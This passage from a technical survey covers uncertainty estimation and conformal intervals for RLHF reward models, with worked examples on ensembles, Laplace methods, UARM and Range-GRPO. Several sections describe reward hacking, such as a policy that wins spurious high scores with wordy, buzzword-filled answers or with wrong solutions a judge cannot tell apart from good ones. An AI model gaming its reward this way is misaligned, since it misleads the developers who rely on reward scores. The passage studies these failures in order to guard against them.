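The next step measures how sharply J rises around that minimum. If p = σ(θᵀd) is the predicted probability for a pair, the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is

H = Σ p(1 − p) ddᵀ + λI.

Each comparison adds curvature along the direction in which its two responses differ. The Laplace approximation treats J as exactly quadratic near the minimum, which makes the posterior over the weights a normal distribution with mean θ_MAP and covariance H⁻¹. The reward of a new response is a weighted sum of these normally distributed weights, so it is also normal, with mean θ_MAPᵀz and standard deviation

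u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

An example with a two-entry embedding shows how this behaves. The first entry measures accuracy and the second measures the amount of Estonian legal language. (Real embeddings have thousands of entries without such neat meanings.) In each of 100 training pairs, one response is higher by 1 in accuracy and the two are equal in legal language. Annotators prefer the more accurate response in 75 pairs, and λ is 1.

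The most probable weights are (1.04, 0). The first is slightly below log 3 = 1.10, the value that fits the 75 percent share exactly, because the prior pulls it towards zero. The second stays at zero because no comparison bears on it. The predicted probability is 0.74, so each pair contributes 0.193 to the first diagonal entry of H. The entries are then 100 × 0.193 + 1 = 20.3 and 0 + 1 = 1, which gives these results:

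| Embedding z | Reward | Uncertainty u | u without the p(1 − p) weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.04 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| (3, 0) | 3.13 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0, 3) | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| (3, 3) | 3.13 | 3.07 | 3.01 |

Along the second direction, the uncertainty comes from the prior alone and grows in proportion to the distance from zero. The responses at (3, 0) and (3, 3) have the same reward, but the one at (3, 3) has more than four times the uncertainty. Like the spread of an ensemble, this is epistemic uncertainty.

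The last column shows a shortcut that *RewardUQ* takes, which is to drop the factors p(1 − p). These factors change whenever the weights change, so a pipeline that keeps adding labels would otherwise have to recompute the whole sum each time. But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so the shortcut counts every comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. In directions with plenty of data, this cuts the uncertainty roughly in half or more.

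The uncertainty of a single reward can also greatly overstate the uncertainty of a comparison. Two Estonian letters at (1, 3) and (0, 3) each have a reward uncertainty of about 3.0. Because the letters differ only in accuracy, the uncertainty of the gap between their rewards is just √(dᵀH⁻¹d) = 0.22. *RewardUQ* builds its interval for a comparison by comparing the upper bound of one reward with the lower bound of the other. This adds the two uncertainties, giving about 6.0, and makes a pair that the model can rank quite reliably look very uncertain.

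### Laplace-LoRA

The same approximation can cover weights inside the network. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied a method called Laplace-LoRA to reward models. They first trained a reward model with a LoRA adapter in the usual way, which gives the most probable adapter weights. They then computed the Hessian over those weights and inverted it to get a covariance matrix Σ. Finally, they treated the reward as a linear function of the adapter weights near θ_MAP:

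r(θ) ≈ r(θ_MAP) + gᵀ(θ − θ_MAP).

The variance of the reward is gᵀΣg, where the gradient g lists how much this response's reward changes with each adapter weight. For a linear head, g is z, and the variance is again zᵀH⁻¹z. The score stays the same, so a developer can add this uncertainty estimate to a reward model after training. Yang and colleagues found that subtracting a penalty based on the uncertainty reduced overoptimization in best-of-n sampling.

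*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared Laplace-LoRA with LoRA ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and newer Bayesian methods, mostly on multiple-choice questions and not on reward models. Laplace-LoRA performed inconsistently, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than any other method's. On a commonsense reasoning task, Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary fine-tuning when the training set was small, but the difference disappeared as the set grew.

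Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, often did about as well. It divides all of a model's raw outputs by one number, fitted on validation data. For a reward model, that would mean dividing every score gap by the same number. This can correct general overconfidence, but a gap of zero stays at zero, so the method cannot distinguish two equally good summaries from two letters that the model has no basis for ranking.

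### Heads that output their own uncertainty

A mean-variance head outputs a mean r and a standard deviation s for each response, and models the reward as normally distributed with those parameters. The probability that A beats B is then the average of σ(r(A) − r(B) + ε), where ε is normal noise with mean zero and variance s(A)² + s(B)². The noise pulls this probability towards one half. If r(A) − r(B) is 2, the probability is 0.88 without noise and about 0.73 when s is 2 for both responses.

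The head measures aleatoric uncertainty. It learns to output a large s where annotators disagree, and more labels would not reduce s there. The network has no relevant data for an Estonian letter, so nothing forces s to be large.

A single comparison also cannot distinguish noise from a small gap, because a gap of 1 without noise gives a probability of 0.73 as well. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains its head on the share of several annotators who chose each response, and adds "anchor" data to the comparisons.

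Ensembles can also be trained to represent disagreement between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a small set of reward models so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of annotators who do. Two to four models were often enough to match those shares noticeably better than one. The spread of such an ensemble reflects differences in taste, so a pipeline that treated it as a lack of data would waste labels on questions that labels cannot settle.

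Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, also use a head with two outputs, a utility and a confidence score. Their model takes N example comparisons along with the prompt and adapts its preferences to them. The two outputs define a Beta distribution over the probability that one response beats another. Its mean is σ of the gap in utility, and a concentration τ, computed from the confidence scores, determines how narrow it is. The loss combines a term for how well the distribution fits the observed choice with a penalty, weighted by λ/N, for departing from a uniform prior.

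Hong and colleagues prove that, for any one comparison, the loss is lowest at

τ = 2 + N/λ.

With λ = 1, the best concentration τ is 3 for one example and 18 for sixteen, regardless of what the responses contain. With sixteen examples, τ is 18 whether annotators split evenly or three to one on a pair, and only the mean changes. The ideal confidence therefore depends on the number of examples, not on how much training data resembles the case at hand. A trained network may depart from this ideal because it uses the same weights for every pair, but the loss does not train it to flag an unfamiliar letter.

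### A weak link between disagreement and error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether an ensemble's disagreement is useful in practice and obtained a largely negative result. They trained reward models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, each with a new random final layer. For each member, they randomly counted each comparison either twice or not at all, with equal probability.

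The first experiments tested active learning, which means choosing the most informative examples to label. The 417-million-parameter model received labels for 4,096 comparisons, each chosen from 16 random candidates. One rule chose the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to one half. Another chose the comparison on which the ensemble members' probabilities varied most. A third picked a member at random and chose the candidate to which that member gave the highest reward. Over five runs, no rule did significantly better than choosing at random.

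The uncertainty estimates or the selection rules might have been poor, or the comparisons might all have been about equally informative. To test the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" model on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew labels from those probabilities to train new ensembles, so they knew the aleatoric uncertainty of every pair exactly. They measured the error for each pair as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.

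Disagreement among ensemble members was only weakly related to this error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13 percent of the variation in error. The ensemble's average probabilities were still well calibrated, which is possible because much of the uncertainty in this dataset is aleatoric. A model can learn how often annotators split on a type of summary without usefully indicating where it lacks training data.

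Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to that model, which also limits how much the members disagree. They suggest ensembles of separately pretrained models, which Eisenstein and colleagues later built. Gleave and Irving's results cover a single task and models that are very small by current standards.

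### Choosing what to label

Later work on active learning has given mixed results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on policies of up to 7 billion parameters, repeatedly trained with DPO on freshly labelled responses. The active method chose the prompts where the policy's responses varied most, then the response pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implied reward. It gave no consistent gain in win rate over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for harmlessness, random choice lowered average scores on general benchmarks by about 10 to 12 points, with huge variation between runs, while active choice left them almost unchanged. These results support Gleave and Irving's practical conclusion, but they don't retest their uncertainty estimates because the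 method uses no ensemble.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 language models respond to each prompt, and an ensemble of MLP heads on a frozen model predicts a reward and an uncertainty for each response. A selection rule then sends two of the responses to an AI judge. Datasets built with the best rules matched or beat those built without active learning, using as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

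One of those rules samples a plausible reward for each response from the ensemble's estimates, then pairs the responses with the highest and lowest samples. The other picks the pair whose rewards could differ most within the intervals. Both favour pairs in which one response is probably much better, and both beat a rule that picks the most uncertain pair. Their success shows that an ensemble can help to build a dataset, but much of the benefit may come from its predicted rewards rather than its uncertainties.

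Uncertainty seems to help most where the starting model knows little about the task. Gleave and Irving note that an earlier ensemble method needed fewer labels on about three-quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks its developers tried. Samplawski and colleagues had models match graphs to equations, starting from ten labelled examples and adding ten at a time. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers than models with a single set of weights did. Some of the same researchers had developed the method that did best. On control tasks, Zhou and Biyik's method, which restricts Bayesian inference to a small subspace of the network's weights, matched or beat other Bayesian methods with the same number of labels. By contrast, a pretrained language model already has much of the knowledge needed to judge summaries.

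### Four methods compared in RewardUQ

Most of these studies use one uncertainty method each, so their results are hard to compare. *RewardUQ* tested four under a common procedure:

| Method | What varies | Largest starting model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP heads | 20 heads on a frozen model | 32 billion |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters of rank 16 | 4 billion |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20 random masks on one DPO-trained model | 4 billion |
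| Bayesian linear head | Posterior over one layer of weights | 32 billion |

The team started from Qwen3 models, which are general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The team tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-labelled comparisons, using about 62,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. It then repeated the training on two other sets, of 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested all the trained models on RewardBench.

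Each method gives a response the interval r ± βu, where β scales the width. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. A good method makes many confident correct predictions and few confident errors. To combine the two, let w be the overall accuracy, CT the share of all pairs that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. The ranking score is

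CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 40 of them confidently, and makes 4 confident errors. Its score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36 = 0.37. Each confident error lowers the score 2.3 times as much as a confident correct prediction raises it.

Even so, the score favours accuracy more than its purpose suggests. If the same model reported no uncertainty, every prediction would be confident and its score would be 0.80/0.84 − 0.20/0.36 = 0.40, which would rank it above the version that avoided 16 of the 20 confident errors. At 90 percent accuracy, such a model would score 0.62. *RewardUQ* limits this problem by first rejecting settings with poor calibration on the validation data, but a high score can still come more from accuracy than from good uncertainty estimates.

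The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the MLP heads after training on UltraFeedback. Interval width may have affected this order, because narrower intervals make more predictions confident. *RewardUQ* set β to 0.5 for the Bayesian head and 2 for the MLP heads and dropout. The ranking score improved by smaller amounts as models grew, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence.

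The starting model mattered more than the method. Skywork models gave higher accuracy and more confident correct predictions than plain Qwen3 models. The advantage was greatest for the Bayesian head and the MLP heads, which depend entirely on a frozen embedding. On plain Qwen3 models, both did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the network itself. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies would have done better with a starting model already trained to predict rewards. That advice is sound but unsurprising, since the Skywork models had already been trained on about 400 times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback contains.

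Calibration varied less between methods. *RewardUQ* measures the ordinary calibration error and a second error for the intervals. To compute the second, it groups response pairs by the upper bound on their preference probability and measures how far the actual frequency exceeds that bound, if at all. If the average upper bound in a group is 0.70, the error is 0.04 when annotators chose the first response 74 percent of the time and zero when they chose it 60 percent of the time.

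The *RewardUQ* paper and its project page give different limits for this interval error because they describe different sets of models. The figure of 0.01 applies to Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. Across all models, the paper reports that the interval error is "typically" below 0.04 and the ordinary calibration error below 0.10. The project page omits "typically" and says that every method stays below both limits, but the paper also describes a sharp spike in interval error for MLP heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The paper presents these results only as graphs, so its more cautious wording is the better guide.

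A low interval error is also easy to achieve with wide intervals, because the measure detects only intervals that are too narrow. An interval from 0 to 1 for every comparison would have zero error but be useless.

### When the responses change

*RewardUQ* did not optimize a policy against any of its reward models, in order to study uncertainty estimates without the complications of downstream training. But RewardBench is a fixed set of responses, so the results cannot show whether the estimates remain reliable for responses from a policy trained to maximize a reward model's score.

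In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) used a language model as the oracle to relabel UltraFeedback responses. They trained an ensemble of five preference models, which compare two responses directly, on separate sets of prompts. They then sorted 37,614 held-out comparisons by the variance of the five predicted probabilities. The ensemble agreed with the oracle on 92.0 percent of comparisons in the tenth with the least variance and 59.4 percent in the tenth with the most. A randomly chosen error had a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

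This looks better than Gleave and Irving's result, but the test was easier. It counted every mismatch with a yes-or-no label as an error, even on near-ties. For the same spread in score gaps, the models' probabilities also vary more near one half. If the score gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5, the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.13 when their average is 0.5 and about 0.02 when it is 0.95. High variance therefore partly identifies close calls, which a single model's predicted probability would also identify.

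Formenti and colleagues next trained two policies against the ensemble. The first learned to write responses that would produce little disagreement, and the second learned to write an alternative to each one that would produce as much disagreement as possible. On new prompts, 33.7 percent of the resulting pairs exceeded a variance threshold that only 10 percent of the original policies' pairs had exceeded.

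After training, the same amount of disagreement indicated a lower risk of error. Among the original policies' pairs above the threshold, the ensemble's average prediction was wrong about 44 percent of the time, judging from the reported shares. Among the trained policies' pairs above the threshold, it was wrong 29.7 percent of the time. Disagreement was still informative, since the error rate for all pairs from the trained policies was 19.4 percent, but a developer who relied on the earlier error rate for that threshold would have overestimated the risk by about half.

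In this experiment the error was on the side of caution, because one policy favoured responses on which the models disagreed. Training with a penalty for disagreement instead pushes the policy towards responses that all the models score alike, including any that they all overrate.

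## Conformal intervals for rewards and the conditions of their guarantee

Conformal prediction guarantees how often the true rating will lie within a given distance of a reward model's score. It measures the model's errors on rated responses and assumes that the next error will resemble them. An ensemble's spread or a Bayesian posterior indicates which scores are doubtful but gives no such guarantee. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the early 2000s (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*).

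### An interval from ten errors

Split conformal prediction, the usual version, needs a calibration set of rated responses that the reward model did not train on. Suppose people have rated ten such responses from 0 to 10, and the reward model predicts ratings on the same scale. Its absolute errors, in order, are

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 2.1.

Let α be the acceptable miss rate, here 0.2 for 80 percent coverage. With n errors, the required rank is

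k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Here 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so k is 9, and the ninth smallest error is 1.3. If the model predicts 6.0 for a new response, the interval runs from 4.7 to 7.3. For 90 percent coverage, k is 10 and the interval is 6.0 ± 2.1. For 95 percent, k is 11, but there are only ten errors, so the interval is infinite.

The proof takes a few lines. Add the new response's unknown error to the ten known ones, and assume that the eleven are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Then, if no two are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 11. The interval contains the true rating exactly when that rank is 9 or less, so

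P(interval contains the true rating) = k/(n + 1) = 9/11 ≈ 0.82.

Because k is rounded up, the coverage probability is at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise it. The proof requires no assumptions about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the reward model, but a bad reward model results in wide intervals.

The 82 percent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new responses. The true coverage varies between sets of ten with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 calibration responses, that falls to 1.3 points. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied split conformal prediction to ratings from language-model judges and used the interval's width to measure uncertainty.

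### Comparisons do not supply ratings

An error is the difference between a prediction and an observed rating, and most preference data contain no ratings. Bradley-Terry scores also have no fixed zero point, so a response has no single true reward for an interval to contain. A developer therefore needs to find or collect a dataset with absolute ratings.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, derive intervals for the gap between two rewards from comparisons alone. They begin with a conformal set for the annotator's choice, which may contain "A wins", "B wins" or both, and which includes the actual choice at a rate of at least 1 − γ. They then keep every reward gap for which the Bradley-Terry model gives that set a probability of at least 1 − γ/α. Since the chance of a choice outside the set averages at most γ, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds γ/α in at most a share α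 of cases. The true gap therefore lies outside the range at most that often.

With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.25, the required probability is 0.8. If the set contains only "A wins", the range includes all gaps above log 4 ≈ 1.39. If the set contains both outcomes, the range includes every possible gap. Sets with both outcomes would occur often at these settings, because a set with one outcome can't capture 95 percent of choices on pairs where annotators agree only 60 to 75 percent of the time.

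The guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry model being correct. If the model's probabilities are off by Δ on average, the bound on misses rises to α(1 + Δ/γ). An average error of five percentage points would double the bound here, from 25 to 50 percent. In tests on rankings of six responses, a policy trained against the worst case in each range had about the same pairwise accuracy as plain DPO (66.6 against 66.5 percent), and its conformal sets of possible rankings were 2.8 percent smaller. Liu and colleagues also prove that the ranges can introduce a bias that using more prompts in the optimization does not remove.

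### Average coverage can hide a weak domain

The proof guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all the cases that the calibration data represent. Suppose 80 percent of cases are everyday questions, with 98 percent coverage, and 20 percent are legal letters, with 58 percent coverage. The average is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90, so the 90 percent guarantee holds. Every interval has the same width, set mostly by the small errors on everyday questions, so a pipeline that uses width to measure uncertainty would treat the legal scores as just as reliable as the everyday ones.

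Group-wise calibration sorts each domain's errors separately and takes the error at the required rank. The same proof applies within each domain, provided that domain's calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable. The legal intervals become wider and the everyday ones narrower.

Calibrating each domain separately takes a lot of data. A finite 90 percent interval needs at least nine ratings per domain, and with exactly nine, its half-width is the largest error seen. Even with 100 ratings, true coverage varies by about three percentage points from one calibration set to another, and a pipeline with 50 domains would need 5,000 ratings for that precision. The developer also has to define the domains without looking at the calibration errors, and coverage can still fall short for some cases within a domain, such as Estonian letters among the English ones.

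The strongest goal is conditional coverage, which means that the interval is right 90 percent of the time for each kind of response. Without further assumptions, no finite calibration set can guarantee this unless the intervals are uselessly wide.

### Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UARM, a method that gives each response an interval of its own width and uses that width to adjust policy training. The reward model's outputs estimate K + 1 evenly spaced quantiles of the rating a response might receive, and the median serves as the reward. For the quantile at level τ, the loss is τ per point when the rating is above the estimate and 1 − τ per point when it is below. At τ = 0.9, the loss per point is nine times as large when the estimate is too low as when it is too high, so the best estimate is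 a value that 90 percent of ratings fall below.

Suppose K is 4 and the quantiles for one response are 1, 5, 6, 7.5 and 10. They form four intervals, each with an estimated 25 percent chance of containing the human rating. The shortest single interval is 5 to 6, the shortest run of two is 5 to 7.5, and the shortest run of three is 5 to 10. If the rating is 7, the run of two is the first of these ranges to contain it, so the response's conformity score is 2. UARM sorts these scores over the calibration set and takes the score at the required rank. If that score is 3, each new response gets its own shortest run of three intervals, which is wide when the response's quantiles are far apart.

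The rank proof gives marginal coverage as before. Pan and colleagues also prove that conditional coverage holds in the limit if the estimated quantiles become accurate everywhere and the distribution of ratings has a single peak. The first condition is a strong assumption for a reward model. Like a mean-variance head, the quantiles mostly capture aleatoric uncertainty, so the interval for an unfamiliar Estonian letter can be narrow and miss the true rating.

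UARM next treats the interval as measurement noise, and computes the noise's standard deviation by dividing the interval's full width by z, which is 1.645 for a 90 percent interval. This appears to be a mistake. If the errors are normal with standard deviation s, a 90 percent interval extends 1.645s on each side, so its full width is 3.29s, and dividing by 1.645 gives 2s. The printed formula thus doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. Elsewhere the paper measures uncertainty by the half-width, which would give s when divided by z, but the printed algorithm also uses the full width.

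Let N be the noise variance of one response, r its reward and μ the mean reward of the group of responses to the same prompt. UARM estimates the variance due to real differences in quality as

S = max(0, group variance − average N) + a small constant,

and replaces the ordinary GRPO advantage with

S/(S + N) × (r − μ)/√S.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, while a wordy one full of bold type and buzzwords gets a spurious 20 and raises the group mean to 9. Ordinary GRPO then gives the wordy answer an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15. These figures imply a group variance of about 44.

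For example, suppose the 90 percent interval is 19.7 points wide for the wordy answer and 3.3 points wide for each of the other three. The corrected formula gives standard deviations of 6 and 1, while the printed formula gives 12 and 2.

| Advantage | Wordy answer (20) | Good answer (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | +1.66 | −0.15 |
| UARM, noise from half the width | +0.92 | −0.17 |
| UARM, noise as printed | +0.17 | −0.25 |

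Both versions weaken the push towards the wordy answer, the printed one more so. But training still makes the good answer less likely, because μ is the unweighted mean and the spurious 20 raises it. The doubled noise can also erase a whole group's update. If the wordy answer's interval were a third wider, the average noise variance under the printed formula would be 67, which exceeds the group variance of 44. S would then shrink to the small constant, and all four advantages would be close to zero.

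Tian, Li and colleagues (*STAR-GRPO*, 2026) prove that this weakness affects any method that reweights advantages after ordinary normalization. If one of eight responses has a spuriously high reward and the other seven have equal rewards, each of the seven gets an advantage of −0.38, however small a weight the outlier then receives. Their method applies the weights earlier, when it estimates the center of the group's rewards.

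Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, compare responses in pairs instead. Each response has an interval with midpoint c and half-width h, and its advantage in a group of G is

(1/G) Σ (c_i − c_j) × λ/(h_i + h_j + λ),

where λ sets how quickly wide intervals lose influence. With the widths above and λ = 3, the good answer's advantage turns positive, at +0.33, because its comparison with the wordy answer counts for less than half as much as its other comparisons. The wordy answer still gets +2.27. These values are not divided by the group's standard deviation, so the comparable figures without uncertainty are −1 and +11.

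### What the UARM results measure

Pan and colleagues tested UARM on three datasets with absolute ratings: HelpSteer (helpfulness), UltraFeedback (overall quality) and PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm). They set aside 20 percent of each training set for calibration. Each method ranked the test responses by uncertainty, and the team evaluated that method's predictions on the least uncertain half. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

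| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Weighted conformal | 0.438 | 0.646 | 0.883 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.476 | 0.678 | 0.905 |
| Best competitor | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, with the largest improvement on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.013, against 0.042 for the next best). This is fair evidence that it can identify responses whose ratings it predicts well. But a higher R² can come from better predictions as well as from better uncertainty estimates, and the reported results don't include coverage, so they don't test the guarantee.

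According to the abstract, UARM also reduces reward hacking and improves the trained policy, but the results table covers only offline prediction. The limitations section leaves broader tests of online training to future work. The four-response case illustrates how the method should help but is not a training experiment.

### A policy that moves away

The guarantee requires the policy's responses to be exchangeable with the calibration responses, but training is meant to change the policy. Even a change in the mix of domains can lower average coverage. If legal letters rise from 20 to 50 percent of the cases in the earlier example, average coverage falls from 90 to 78 percent, although coverage within each domain stays the same.

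Best-of-n sampling breaks exchangeability even when the policy stays the same. Suppose 16 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent and symmetric. Each response then has a 5 percent chance of being overrated by too much for a 90 percent interval to contain its true rating. The system picks the most overrated of the 16, so the interval contains the true rating only if none of the 16 is overrated by that much, which has probability 0.95¹⁶ = 0.44. For best-of-4, the probability is 0.81. A developer can restore the guarantee by sampling n responses to each calibration prompt and rating the one that the same reward model scores highest, because the calibration responses are then selected in the same way as the responses the system picks in use.

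For any shift in distribution, coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the calibration cases and the new ones, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2). For best-of-4, the KL divergence is at most 0.64 nats, so the distance is at most 0.57, and a 90 percent guarantee drops to 33 percent. The 81 percent coverage computed above is much higher because the bound allows for the worst case. At 2 nats the bound no longer guarantees any coverage, and the best-of-n experiments described earlier went past 8 nats.

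### Reweighting old ratings

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in the distribution. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration case by its likelihood ratio, the probability of such a case now divided by its probability at calibration. The method then adds up the weights in order of increasing error and finds the error at which the sum reaches a share 1 − α of the total. The total includes the new case's weight, since its error is unknown and might be the largest.

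Suppose the three largest of the ten errors came from long responses, and the policy has changed since calibration so that the likelihood of long responses relative to short ones has tripled. For a new long response, the total weight is 7 + 9 + 3 = 19, and 80 percent of that is 15.2. The errors up to 1.3 have a combined weight of only 13, so the half-width grows from 1.3 to 2.1. With a factor of ten instead of three, the total weight is 47, and 80 percent of that is 37.6. All ten calibration errors have a combined weight of only 37, so the interval is infinite.

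The method has three requirements. People must rate a given response as they did before, which is a reasonable assumption when the case is the complete text. The calibration data must include every kind of response that the new policy produces, a condition that *JAWS* (2022) states formally. The developer must know the likelihood ratio, which Barber and colleagues stress has to be exact or closely approximated.

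Language-model policies have an advantage here because both the old and the new policy can compute the probability of any response, but the ratio of the two probabilities can be very large. At a divergence of 8 nats, a typical response from the new policy is about e⁸ ≈ 3,000 times as likely as it was under the old one. The calibration responses are weighted by this ratio and their weights average 1, so a finite 90 percent interval would need roughly 9 × 3,000 = 27,000 rated responses from the old policy. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem for prompts, where the ratio can be so uneven that the prediction set becomes the entire output space, which is valid but useless.

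One way to shrink the ratios is to describe each response by a few features. Range-GRPO, by Lee and colleagues, does this and is the most direct attempt to keep reward intervals valid during training. A language-model judge assigns each response to one of a small number of judgment states. A scorer fitted to labelled data predicts the reward from the state, and its errors on further labelled responses form the calibration set. Each training step samples responses from the current policy and trains a classifier to distinguish their states from the original ones. The classifier's probabilities give the likelihood ratios for new intervals. Lee and colleagues note that UARM makes no explicit correction for shifts in the response distribution.

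On reasoning benchmarks, Range-GRPO beat the strongest of the other semi-supervised methods tested by a relative 5.2 percent on tasks like those in training and 7.0 percent on different ones. Those gains come from the pairwise advantages and the shift correction together. Coverage also requires that responses in the same judgment state have about the same true rewards before and after training. Reward hacking can violate this assumption. If the policy learns to write wrong solutions that the judge puts in the same state as good ones, the true rewards in that state fall, but the classifier detects no change.

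When only the mix of known domains changes, the ratios are much easier to estimate. When legal letters rise from 20 to 50 percent of cases, each legal case gets a weight of 2.5 and each everyday case 0.625. *CS-WCP* (2026) develops this approach for language-model judges, estimating the shares from samples and lowering the guaranteed coverage to account for possible errors in the estimates. The approach can't detect a policy that writes worse legal letters while their share stays the same.

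Another option is to limit how far the policy moves. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy whose outputs people have already checked for violations. It caps the likelihood ratio between the optimized policy and the safe one, using the checked outputs to choose the loosest cap that keeps the expected violation rate below a chosen limit. The system enforces the cap during generation by rejecting some of the optimized policy's responses. The cap also limits the weights, which prevents the explosion calculated above. The method controls violations at deployment but does not produce reward intervals.

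Prinster and colleagues also warn that conformal intervals lose their guarantee if a developer uses them to choose the policy, because the choice then depends on the calibration data and favors policies whose risk those data happen to understate. The same applies to UARM and similar methods, where intervals from one calibration set influence every update. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls this dependence feedback covariate shift and distinguishes it from ordinary covariate shift, in which the new distribution doesn't depend on the calibration data.

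### Fresh ratings during training

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, needs no likelihood ratios. It checks each interval against the true rating and then changes the working miss rate:

α_next = α_now + η × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not. With a target α of 0.1 and a step size η of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens later intervals, and each hit raises it by 0.001. The two balance at one miss for every nine hits, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10 percent however the data change. But this guarantee concerns the average over a long run, not the next response, and a policy can exploit a new flaw before the intervals have widened. The method also needs true ratings of the policy's current output throughout training.

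Those ratings are easy to get where a program can check the answers. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated every 50 steps on 200 held-out problems, using fresh answers from the current policy. Coverage never fell more than 0.2 percentage points below the target at any checkpoint. The thresholds set how many answers to sample for each problem, which cut the number of sampled answers by 49 to 70 percent at similar accuracy. They are not used to judge how far to trust a reward, because the rewards come from the checker. *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on policy updates from a rolling window of recent steps and includes a term for drift in its error bound. It needs no ratings because it tracks the policy's own change in probability.

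Open-ended responses have no checker, so people would have to rate them. On C-GRPO's schedule, rating one response to each of 200 prompts every 50 steps would require 1,200 ratings in a 300-step run. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of comparisons often used to train a reward model, but it supports only average coverage. Collecting 100 ratings in each of 50 domains every 50 steps would require 30,000 ratings over the same run.

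Other recent methods use conformal calibration for narrower purposes. STAR-GRPO scores every response in two ways and reduces a response's influence when its scores differ by more than a conformal threshold. The method guarantees that at most a share α of clean responses lose influence. This guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which Tian and colleagues say training on the policy's own output does not automatically provide. In a medical experiment, an independent judge's score was 0.317 with STAR-GRPO and 0.271 with ordinary GRPO, although the reward being optimized ended slightly lower with STAR-GRPO. This is encouraging evidence for checking one score against another, but not for conformal calibration, because the experiment used a fixed threshold.

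*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal sets of answers to weight preference pairs, both when training a reward model and in DPO. Scores from a GPT-4o judge were 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100 higher than with unweighted training. The weights reflect how typical an answer is of the model that wrote it, so they carry no guarantee about the rewards the policy later receives.

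## The theory of training on an uncertain reward

Policy training needs one number for each response. When an ensemble or a posterior supplies several plausible rewards, the pipeline has to reduce them to one before it can update the policy. Coste and colleagues proposed three rules for the scores of K reward models:

- mean: the average score, μ
- worst case: the lowest score
- variance-penalized: μ − λσ², where σ² is the variance of the scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty

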